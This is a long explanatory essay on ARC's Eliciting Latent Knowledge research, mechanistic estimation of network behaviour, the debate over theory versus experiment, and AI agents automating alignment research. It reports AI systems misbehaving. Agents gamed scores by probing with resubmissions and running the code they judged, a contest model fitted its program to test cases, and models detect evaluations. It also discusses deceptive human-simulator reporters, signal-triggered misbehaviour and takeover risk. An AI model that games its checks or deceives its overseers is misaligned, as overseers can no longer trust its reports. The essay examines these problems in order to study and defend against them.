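The guarantee applies to the average over networks with random weights, which don't do anything useful. Training can make particular high-order relationships between neurons important, and the method leaves most of those out. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The result on random networks is part of the base case, because every network has random weights before training. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

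### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how much harder this is. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
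| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC considers a network understood if it can work out the network's accuracy from its weights. The 10-parameter network's task is to find the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC showed that the network compares the two numbers and, where mistakes are possible, gives them equal weight to within about 1 part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated that the network should make a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

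ARC also checks how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Its explanation of this network relies on facts about the weights that would hold by chance about one time in 2⁴⁰. Training plausibly selected the weights about that strongly, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling the explanation complete.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. For example, one stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest, and others store the largest with a different number excluded. This gave ARC enough insight to design a larger network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and small errors in its description of the network add up. ARC therefore can't estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling can, and says that doing so would be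 "a major research breakthrough". The largest language models, which can easily do the same task, have trillions of parameters.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on ARC's methods for random networks. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives a network's weights and must estimate its average outputs with a limited number of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to find out how far AI can advance this kind of research.

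The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, attributes this largely to depth. Tracking third-order cumulants improved the estimates 46-fold in networks with 4 layers but only 1.3-fold in networks with 32. The survey covers only published methods, and the contestants at the top of the leaderboard had not published theirs.

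For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organizers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant-based methods more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that their cumulant-based program was in about tenth place partway through the phase. The contest offered $150,000 over the two phases, including separate prizes for the best algorithmic ideas. For those prizes, ARC prefers mechanistic methods, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

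The first phase's result shows that ARC has not yet completed even the base case of its plan. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is only that a good enough mechanistic method exists, and contestants may not have found it. ARC had also said beforehand that its own methods break down in deep networks.

### What is still missing

Winer's account from June 2026 lists five ingredients of the plan and is frank about how far each has come.

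| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimates that match sampling | Results for several kinds of random network and function |
| Finding structure as training creates it | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handling real-world data | A set of bounded technical questions, on which ARC has spent very little time |
| A precise definition of good behaviour to train towards | Very little recent work; in Winer's view, the most neglected part |
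| Anomaly detection (optional) | No precise conjecture |

Winer says that continued failure to find good examples of the second ingredient, structure, would be "a huge red flag".

Explaining a finished network may also be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would not reveal how the network works. ARC therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record each structure as it forms. This could double the cost of training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

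The most detailed criticism comes from the former ARC researcher who raised the problem of coarse explanations and left in January 2025, very sceptical of the plan. One obstacle is that some facts have no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to take that pattern as given. But if an explanation can take observed patterns as given, it could also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which is what developers need explained.

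Another obstacle is deciding how much to explain. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search for the best explanation might use up its computation rediscovering gravity before it found any sign of deception.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now aims to explain everything that follows from a computation and to take only facts about the input data as given. For example, ARC should be able to derive how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, because that follows from the program and its opponent. ARC can take it as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact about the data. But a method that prefers simple facts would not take it as given that a model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The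 new position distinguishes much more clearly between what ARC must explain and what it can take as given, but it also requires ARC to explain every part of a network's computation, which it can't yet do for a network with 432 parameters. Christiano acknowledges that the change makes the plan more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

Very small probabilities are a further problem. A model might plan to misbehave only after receiving a particular signal, such as the factors of a number that nobody has factored. Random inputs would almost never contain the signal, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be close to zero, although someone might send the signal one day. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, personally considers the difficulty of very small estimates one of the most serious objections, along with false alarms in anomaly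 detection and facts that have no explanation inside the network. He still thinks a working theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed.

An outside mathematician who reviewed the programme in 2026 called the result on random networks solid but found no concrete proposals behind the main safety claims. The review also questions how ARC would treat real data. Winer argues that developers can safely learn about a model's inputs by sampling them, because nature, unlike the model, has not been optimized to fool anyone. But AI systems now generate a growing share of other AI systems' inputs, so this assumption is becoming less safe. The reviewer also worried that the same methods could make AI training more efficient. So far that risk looks small, since Wu and colleagues trained a small network using their estimates and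 did no better than ordinary training.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns by hand and reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too. He puts the chance of this at less than 50 percent.

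In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. These goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for trained models, including those trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. The 2021 forecasts were about solving ELK itself, so they aren't directly comparable with this figure. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because there may be a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few other projects would offer a replacement.

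The new plan should at least be easier to judge than the old one. The outcome of the builder-breaker game often depended on the players' judgement. Under the new plan, researchers can check whether an estimate of a network's accuracy is closer than a sampling estimate that uses the same amount of computation. Christiano says that if the plan fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

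## Would more experiments help? The arguments on each side

ARC's plan has changed since 2021, but the organization still puts theory before experiment. Christiano and colleagues gave three reasons for this in the 2021 report:

1. Researchers can test many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one.
2. If a worst-case solution exists, aiming for one greatly narrows the search.
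3. Today's models are too weak to show some of the problems, and once models are strong enough, developers may have little time left to solve them.

If all three are right, progress on ELK is limited by a lack of new ideas. Researchers in the busy field imagined earlier would be running slow tests of poorly chosen methods on the wrong models.

### How much can a test on paper tell?

Testing on paper is quick. Christiano points out in his 2021 essay *My research methodology* that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

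Many machine learning researchers still distrust this kind of work because it seems to lack good feedback and a strong connection to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns. They agree that solid progress is very hard without something like experiment or proof, but they think the builder-breaker game is close enough, because they count an idea that nobody can make precise as a failure.

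*My research methodology* includes a case where this worked. Christiano had imagined a model that predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. Such a model would defeat imitative generalization, the proposal in which people adopt the best-predicting model of the world. But the story was inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then changed the story so that the model reasons at a high level about some things but uses concepts alien to people, and imitative generalization failed again.

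Reasoning alone was enough to find that contradiction. But a consistent story can still describe a network that gradient descent would almost never produce, and reasoning is a poor way to find out how often it would. For example, a breaker could have rejected CCS in minutes by describing a probe that tracks something other than truth. Yet before running the experiments, Burns did not know whether any method could use unlabelled activations to sort statements into true and false better than chance. The breaker's objection would have been correct, but if CCS had been dropped because of it, nobody would have learned that such methods often work.

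### Is the worst case the right standard?

A strict standard narrows the search by eliminating most proposals early. It also means researchers don't have to predict what future AI systems will look like. Christiano adds that the worst-case problem resembles problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often find either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one. In *My research methodology*, he put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent.

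But this argument holds only if a worst-case solution exists. If none does, researchers will find nothing in the narrowed search and will have passed over methods that would have worked on real systems.

A strict worst-case standard can reject an algorithm that works well in practice. The simplex algorithm, which solves linear programs such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, would fail this standard because its running time grows exponentially on some specially constructed inputs. Yet it is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by showing that small random changes to an input make very long running times unlikely. The bad inputs are isolated, and real problems are almost never among them.

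Bad cases for a reporter might be just as rare, but the SmartVault searches through many plans for one that looks good, while people who plan deliveries don't search for inputs that slow the algorithm down. If the reporter is wrong about only one plan in a million, and that plan gets the best rating, the search may well find it. One reader raised a version of this objection with Burns, arguing that a method based on incidental properties of networks probably won't keep working if people train a model against it. Burns agreed that the method would not be robust enough for that, but thought that an honest system that only answers questions would already be a large step forward.

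Critics have also asked why anyone should expect a worst-case solution. Christiano admits that he would not expect an engineer to design a bridge that stands up in the worst case. His optimism about AI comes from an intuition that if a program he wrote began searching for ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake. He calls the case for his 50 percent estimate a "soup of optimistic intuitions".

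The standard is also vague. A strategy fails if someone can tell a plausible story about how it would fail, but Christiano does not draw a firm line between plausible and implausible stories. Hardly any strategy will pass if every physically possible story counts, and the standard is close to Burns's if only likely stories count. Christiano expects the remaining failure stories to become less plausible as strategies improve.

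Even a strategy with no known counterexample would need a lot of experimental work. Researchers might show on paper that the aligned system costs only a limited amount more to train, but they would still have to measure whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much. Christiano expects this work to take orders of magnitude more effort than the theory. He thinks theorists in cryptography can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system that its security proof doesn't rule out, and an argument about alignment could have similar gaps.

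### Are the models still too weak?

Models are much stronger than they were in 2021. According to *Returning to ARC*, they can already detect when they are being evaluated, and they take unintended actions to succeed, or appear to succeed, at tasks. OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But such behaviour is not the same as a failure of ELK, and not all researchers think current models show the problems that worry them most. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones.

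An experiment on ELK requires a model that knows something its evaluators don't and can predict what they will conclude. Current language models meet both conditions on many subjects, so the weakness of models is no longer a good general reason to put off experiments. The difficulty is finding questions where researchers can establish both what the model knows and what the right answer is.

Ontology mismatch is the main exception. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may still be close to ours however capable they are. Christiano has suggested studying networks that never learned from true sentences, such as those that play Go, and Burns was already working on something similar. A strong Go network evaluates positions better than any person but has no built-in way to put its judgements into words. Researchers could train a reporter on positions that amateurs understand,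 ask the reporter whether a group of stones will survive in a position that baffles experts, and check the answer with a long computer search. That would test a kind of ontology mismatch without waiting for better language models.

Events have strengthened the worry that developers will have little time. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right, it made sense to start on the theory in 2021, but that urgency is now a reason to run the experiments that stronger models allow.

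### Would watching methods fail supply the missing idea?

A supporter of experiments could accept that ELK needs a new idea and expect failed experiments to suggest it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he "wouldn't bet on it". He compares a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face to get a reward with one that tries to take over the US government. The second behaves like the first but is more capable, so the change from one to the other need not involve anything conceptually surprising. Someone who already understands the first failure might therefore learn little from watching the second.

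He also expects existing approaches to fail together. Many alignment researchers adjust how they train models in the hope that the models will generalize well. But very capable models may do whatever training rewards, regardless of these adjustments. If so, methods that rely on these adjustments would all fail for the same reason, and testing more of them would not help.

The history of CCS suggests that experiments can shape an idea more than Christiano's example implies. Burns first thought about the problem until it seemed that a method like CCS should exist. The first experiments showed nothing for a while. Then a version based on principal component analysis sometimes worked, and Burns noticed that a good direction was often among the two with the most variance, but not always the first. This led to a version that ignored how much variance a direction had. Burns came to see that version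 as a search for consistent answers only after thinking about why it worked, and more experiments then produced CCS. Burns might not have reached the idea of consistency without the experiments, though they did not supply it by themselves.

This example does not refute Christiano, though, because he was writing about watching established methods break down as models improve, while Burns was trying to make a new method work. It does show that a field busy with experiments would probably have some new ideas, as long as its researchers stopped to ask why they got the results they did.

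Christiano now gives experiments a larger role than ARC's work might suggest. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with new methods. He now thinks building such understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with a small share for the most promising new methods. In reply to a reader, he added that developers could significantly reduce the chance of an AI takeover by pushing existing methods much harder. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

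In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that no big theoretical insight is coming and that experimental work is all that matters. He concluded that researchers should do theoretical and experimental work at the same time, partly because experiments might reveal facts that make alignment easier.

Others have moved further towards experiment. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. It now picks problems it can work on directly and measures progress by experiment. This is some evidence about what experienced researchers find productive, but a team can make measurable progress on other problems without getting closer to solving ELK.

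### The case for starting with real networks

Burns argues for experiments whose results would carry over to later systems. Much theoretical work on alignment seems to Burns either ungrounded, because it relies on assumptions that nobody can check, or intractable, because it considers only the worst case. Much experimental work gets feedback from its results but may not apply to later systems. For example, people can judge most answers from a human-level model, so a method that relies on their judgement may look good now and fail once models know more than people do.

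The first part of the argument is that trained networks often have a simple structure that nobody designed. Early language models represented each word as a list of numbers. If you subtract the list for "man" from the list for "king" and add the list for "woman", the result is close to the list for "queen". A linear probe can sort the activations of some image models into categories such as breeds of dog, even though the models were trained without labels. Language models also seem to have a simple representation of whether a text is positive or negative. If they represent truth just as simply, a simple probe could read it.

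A builder in ARC's game can't use this argument, because the breaker can choose a predictor that lacks the structure. However, Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part with any given desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part. This helps Burns, because someone who wants to read truth from a model may need only one suitable part, as long as it covers the questions people ask.

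Burns also thinks that if a method works without human labels on questions people can answer, that is some evidence it would work on questions they can't. Such a method doesn't depend on people knowing which answers are right, so it wouldn't fail just because they no longer do. The evidence is limited because a more capable model might represent truth differently.

Christiano replied that labels matter less than how simply the model represents truth. If truth corresponds to a single direction in the activations, reading that direction is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the 2021 report, and a probe trained with labels should find it too. Christiano sees label-free methods mainly as a check. If a probe does well only with labels, researchers should suspect that it has learned the labels' peculiarities.

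Burns also needed a way to separate what a model believes from what people would say, because a label-free method might find both without showing which is which. Burns proposed comparing the two on questions that only a superhuman model could answer, and one such comparison would be enough to tell them apart. The representation of human opinion should give each answer a probability of about 50 percent, because people don't know, while the representation of the model's own belief should give a probability near 0 or 100 percent.

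This could work for questions that people know they can't answer. It wouldn't work for the forged footage, where people would be confident that the diamond is safe. The two representations would then encode confident but conflicting answers, so confidence wouldn't show which one was the model's own belief.

### A shortage of tests

Burns was unusually explicit about what the CCS experiments did not show. The right-hand column lists what Burns thought was missing or how much it mattered.

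| What the experiments did not show | Burns's view of the gap |
|---|---|
| That future models will represent truth simply when people don't know the answer | A prediction, which the results did not test |
| That existing models have beliefs in a meaningful sense | Possibly not essential |
| That anyone can separate a model's beliefs from what a person would say | Further label-free constraints |
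| That the method can recover superhuman knowledge | A good way to test it |
| That the method can detect lies by a model that is actively deceiving people | A good way to test it, and perhaps changes to the method |
| That the method is reliable enough to use | More refinement through experiments |

Researchers need a new idea to separate a model's beliefs from human opinion, and more experiments to make the method reliable. But for superhuman knowledge and active deception, Burns thought they mainly lacked good tests, rather than ideas or experiments. If so, a better method might already exist or be easy to find, but researchers would have no way to recognize it. Running more experiments would produce thousands of scores that didn't answer the question.

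A suitable test has to meet several conditions at once:

- The evaluators get the answer wrong, and a model could predict that they would.
- The model knows the right answer.
- The researchers know it too, or can find it out later.
- Nobody has planted the falsehood in a way that makes it unusually easy to find.

Experimenters have made progress on this since 2022. The vault made of code has measurements that mislead an observer, and the censored Chinese models make false statements that no experimenter planted. But meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Experimenters who plant a falsehood know exactly what it is, but they may have made it easy to detect. If they look for natural falsehoods instead, they have to find out what the model believes, which is close to the problem they are trying to solve.

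Theory can help even if it never produces a worst-case solution. Christiano and colleagues argue that experimenters can learn what to measure from a clear account of how a strategy could fail. They think most people who are optimistic about alignment expect either that ELK will be easy in practice or that people can avoid it by relying on weaker AI systems whose work they can check. Experiments could test both hopes, but only if someone has worked out what failure would look like. The distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator came from theoretical work, and without it an experimenter might not think to include evaluators who are confidently wrong.

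### Does ELK miss the hard part?

Some critics doubt that more experiments or more theory on ELK would help much. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but their alignment does not.

Soares sees two problems for ELK at that point. The first is that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Most of what people know about technology came from culture rather than genetic changes, and an AI system might likewise learn in ways that its training procedure doesn't control. In that case, developers who found bad behaviour could not easily train it away.

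The second problem is that the reporter might stop understanding the model. Soares imagines someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learns to decode what they see. The decoder works well on early primates, but then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and a tool for reading the visual cortex is of little use for reading thoughts about topology. A reporter that still understood the model would have to be very capable, and developers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

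Christiano found this too vague to work with and asked for a specific description of what the model might be computing when the reporter failed. ARC had already considered ways for a model to gain abilities without gradient descent, such as searching for good strategies internally or reasoning about how to think better. He thought some of these posed real problems but that none was clearly fatal. He also pictured the reporter changing along with the model, so that at each small step of training, developers would only have to slightly adjust a reporter that had worked just before.

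Another researcher objected that finding such a description may be the hard part. If so, people who work only on problems they can already describe concretely might never get to that part. Christiano answered that "concrete" didn't have to mean "formal", and that the strategies he knew of failed for more basic reasons long before a sharp left turn.

If Soares is right, the field needs a new idea about a different problem, and current experiments would miss that problem because no present model has gone through the change. Researchers could still test a mild version of the change. They could train a reporter on a model, let the model learn something new without changing its weights, for instance by reading and taking notes, and check whether the reporter still answers accurately about what the model learned. If the reporter failed even after this mild change, Soares's second problem would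 look more serious, but success would provide little reassurance about a much larger change.

### How much can a test change the odds?

Suppose that a reporter has passed training and is equally likely to be honest or to be a human simulator. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new test result:

odds after = odds before × P(result if honest) / P(result if simulating)

In the first test, researchers ask 1,000 questions whose answers people can check. Suppose an honest reporter has a 95 percent chance of passing, since it might make ordinary mistakes. A human simulator gives the same answers to these questions, so it is equally likely to pass. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the chance of honesty stays at 50 percent, and another hundred tests of this kind would not change it.

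In the second test, the people who label the training data know less than the model. Researchers train the reporter on questions that these people get right, then ask it questions that they would get wrong. The researchers know the correct answers but have withheld them from training. Suppose the reporter is equally likely to be honest or a simulator, and that an honest reporter would pass 90 percent of the time and a simulator 30 percent. A pass triples the odds of honesty, so its probability rises from 50 to 75 percent. A failure multiplies the odds by 10/70, or one seventh, so the probability falls from 50 to 12.5 percent.

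Each pass triples the odds of honesty only if the test provides fresh evidence. If every test did, two passes would give a 90 percent chance of honesty, and three would give 96 percent. But repeated tests may not provide fresh evidence, because some simulators may imitate the best-informed people, who know everything the researchers know, rather than the labellers.

Suppose that a quarter of simulators are of this well-informed kind and pass 90 percent of the time, as an honest reporter does. The other three quarters imitate the labellers and pass 10 percent of the time. Simulators still pass 30 percent of the time on average, so the first pass has the same effect as before, but later passes have a different effect.

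| Tests passed | Chance of honesty if each test is fresh evidence | Chance of honesty if some simulators are well informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The first few passes almost eliminate the simulators that imitate the labellers. After that, the chance stays at 80 percent, because the test can't distinguish an honest reporter from a well-informed simulator.

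A different kind of test would ask the reporter a question that nobody can answer yet and check its answer later. Before Galle looked through the telescope, for example, someone could have asked where Neptune was. A well-informed simulator would give the experts' best guess, so it would fail when the experts turned out to be wrong. If an honest reporter were also three times as likely as a simulator to pass this test, a single pass would raise the chance that the reporter is honest from 80 to 92 percent, which no number of repetitions of the old test could do. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a better test could be worth more than many additional experiments.

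The calculation applies to only one reporter on one model, so a pass is weak evidence for a worst-case claim, which covers every possible model. The method will pass if the claim is true, but it will probably pass even if the claim is false, because the model on which it would fail may be one that nobody has built.

Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem either. If a reporter gives no dishonest answers to 10,000 randomly chosen questions, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it would answer dishonestly less than about 3 times in 10,000, because

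(1 − 3/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

This limit applies only to questions chosen in the same way. The SmartVault does not choose plans at random, so the plans it finds may be the rare ones on which the reporter fails. ARC is developing mechanistic estimates that are meant to avoid this weakness of sampling.

### A guarantee or a forecast

ARC and Burns are therefore partly answering different questions. ARC wants to know whether a method would work on every possible model, while Burns is asking about the systems people actually build. A finding that settles one question can have little bearing on the other.

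| Finding | Does the method work on every possible model? | Will it work on real systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone describes a consistent imaginary model that defeats it | No | Still possible; it depends how common such models are |
| It passes on questions people can check | Unknown | No more likely than before |
| It passes where the labellers would be wrong | Unknown | More likely |
| It clearly gives answers that the model knows are false | No | Not on that system |

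Burns and Christiano disagreed less about real systems than their methods suggest. When they discussed CCS, Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler for a model than saying whatever minimizes the loss, at least until some time after models pass human level. He called testing this hypothesis a key priority. Burns gave a 75 to 80 percent chance to a similar hypothesis that allowed for small changes to how developers train or prompt the model.

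They differed more about what to do in case the hypothesis is false. Christiano argues that training on behaviour can't directly penalize what a model would do in situations outside the training set, so developers have to bet on how it will generalize. They can use experiments to judge whether the bet looks good, but if it looks bad, the experiments may not provide an alternative, and Christiano wants ARC to have one ready. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

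## What changes when AI systems do the research?

AI agents are making it cheap to run many more experiments, as in the field imagined at the start that runs ten times as many but tries no new kind of proposal. In one 2026 trial, an agent cost about $22 an hour. If progress on ELK is limited by experiments, these agents could speed it up a great deal. If progress is limited by ideas, it depends on whether AI systems can come up with the missing idea and whether people would recognize it.

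How useful AI labour is depends largely on how people check the results. ELK research produces at least four kinds of output.

| Output | Example | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| A method with a score | A probe for quirky models | Test it on questions whose answers they have withheld |
| A theorem | The impossibility results of Friedl and colleagues | Write the proof in a formal language and run a proof checker |
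| A counterexample | A predictor for which a penalty favours the human simulator | Argue about whether the case is consistent and plausible |
| A formulation | A precise conjecture about when an output has an unusual cause | Judge whether it captures the original problem |

### Methods with a score

The trial closest to ELK was about weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The agents could see the teacher's labels but not the correct answers, and a server scored their predictions by the

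performance gap recovered = (P − W) / (S − W)

where P is the accuracy of a student trained with the agent's method, W is the teacher's accuracy, and S is the accuracy of a student trained on correct answers.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the task of choosing the better of two chat replies, and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000.

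One of the agents' methods recovered 93 percent by adapting contrast-consistent search (CCS):

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss. Of the two ways to read its direction, choose the one that agrees with the teacher more often.
2. Train the student mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree.
3. Make small random changes to the student's weights, and move towards the changes that increase its score on unlabelled examples.
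4. Repeat this with 16 random seeds and combine the students' answers.

The score in the third step is the average of

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the probability the student gives to reply A being better when A comes first, and q is the probability it gives to reply B being better when B comes first. The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence, as in the original CCS loss. As with that loss, reversing the student's answers leaves the score unchanged, so only the teacher's labels connect the answers to the truth. The formula could not correct a systematic mistake by the teacher.

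The agents' methods were less reliable outside the task the agents had worked on. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent in maths but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

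The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One ignored the teacher and relied on the most common answer to each maths problem, which was usually right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit without limit, so even legitimate methods were partly tuned to the test questions. The 97 percent is therefore probably somewhat too high.

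A more basic problem for ELK is that the correct answers on the chat task are largely people's own preferences between replies. A student that perfectly predicted those preferences would get a very high score, so an agent trying to maximize the score has no reason to favour a direct translator over a human simulator.

A second trial targeted misbehaviour more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain models to do better on public benchmarks for ten problems, including deception and flattery. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. Anthropic cautions that the human researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks they had not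 seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these benchmarks cover lies that their designers knew how to recognize, so a high score does not show that a model reports everything it knows.

The agents in the second trial mostly refined methods from the research literature. Ninety-eight percent of their proposals for reducing flattery used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. This is roughly what one would expect from a field with plenty of labour and few new ideas.

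In the first trial, Wen and colleagues found some of the agents' methods surprising, such as one that selected training examples partly by whether similar texts had the same label. But when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before running any experiments, agents working from that pool made much less progress. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Agents also converged on similar methods unless people gave each one a different starting direction, even a vague one. The agents needed experiments to tell which ideas were good, and some human help to keep their methods varied.

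Wen and colleagues started from the view that alignment had far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. They concluded that designing evaluations was replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. Burns had said much the same about ELK in 2022.

Studies of AI research in general also show rapid but uneven progress. OpenAI measured its own coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated how often the agents completed research tasks without human help.

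| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. The tasks were assigned, so these rates provide little evidence of how well agents choose what to work on.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from evaluations by the research group METR that models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Such gains do not always help a particular team. Researchers at Arcadia Impact built a system to automate some of their alignment research, and report in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) that it did not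 help them work faster and was useful mainly for collecting examples of how automated research fails.

### Theorems

AI systems can now prove theorems that experts had tried and failed to prove. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure. The system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice.

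People can accept a proof that Lean has checked without trusting the AI system that wrote it, but they still have to decide whether the theorem is about the right thing. Lean could verify that Friedl and colleagues' conclusion follows from their assumptions, but not whether real training is indifferent between honest agents and simulators.

AI provers could still help people improve a definition by exploiting its loopholes. For example, a prover given a version of ARC's matching sampling principle without the second random input could have proved it with explanations that just state the average. That proof would have shown ARC what to fix.

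### Has ARC's estimation problem run out of bottlenecks?

ARC has tried to turn more of its work into problems that AI can help with. It once invited interest from engineers who might automate its research, but had no firm plan to hire any. By 2026 its researchers were using AI extensively, and it was advertising for an automation lead. According to *Returning to ARC*, the job includes building better tools, securing access to models and computing power, and making sure ARC automates its work as quickly as possible.

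Estimating the average output of a network suits this approach. Michael Winer of ARC calls the work "extremely parallelizable", because one person could extend the methods to transformers, the type of network behind language models, while another studies Turing machines. When it announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, ARC said it now looked possible to make progress on some of its core problems by repeatedly improving a well-defined score. But it was unsure whether it would learn anything general from code written mostly by language models.

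The contest suggests that labour no longer limits progress on a problem this precise, since AI systems can supply it, but it does not show the same for ideas. One contestant had language models do almost all the research for an entry, and they ruled out 69 approaches, each with a measurement. In the second phase, the one-person team 504aldo published another 25 approaches that had failed and explained why each did.

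The evidence that AI systems can supply new ideas is weaker. Variations on sampling mostly did best in the first phase, and the contestant with the 69 failed approaches found that the best purely analytic method for its 32-layer networks had about 17 times the error of a sampling method. A few months of cheap AI labour therefore did not produce a clearly superior mechanistic method for deep networks. More capable models might find one soon, as they have found solutions to older open problems. Stating a problem precisely allows a lot of labour to be put into it, but solving it may still require an idea that is hard to find.

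Using AI systems also made the score harder to protect. The same contestant noticed a sudden improvement and asked a second language model to investigate. It found that the first model had fitted the program to the public test cases. ARC had warned that programs could tamper with the tool that counted their arithmetic operations. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned any computation that the tool did not count and cut each team's daily submissions from 50 to 10. Automated checks and AI agents looked for violations, and a person reviewed the unresolved cases.

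ARC may learn nothing about neural networks from a winning program. ARC says in its guidelines for the algorithmic ideas prizes that it is less interested in opaque code optimized by language models, though it welcomes AI-written code that people can understand. Contestants had to disclose if they had not checked a language model's explanation of why their code worked.

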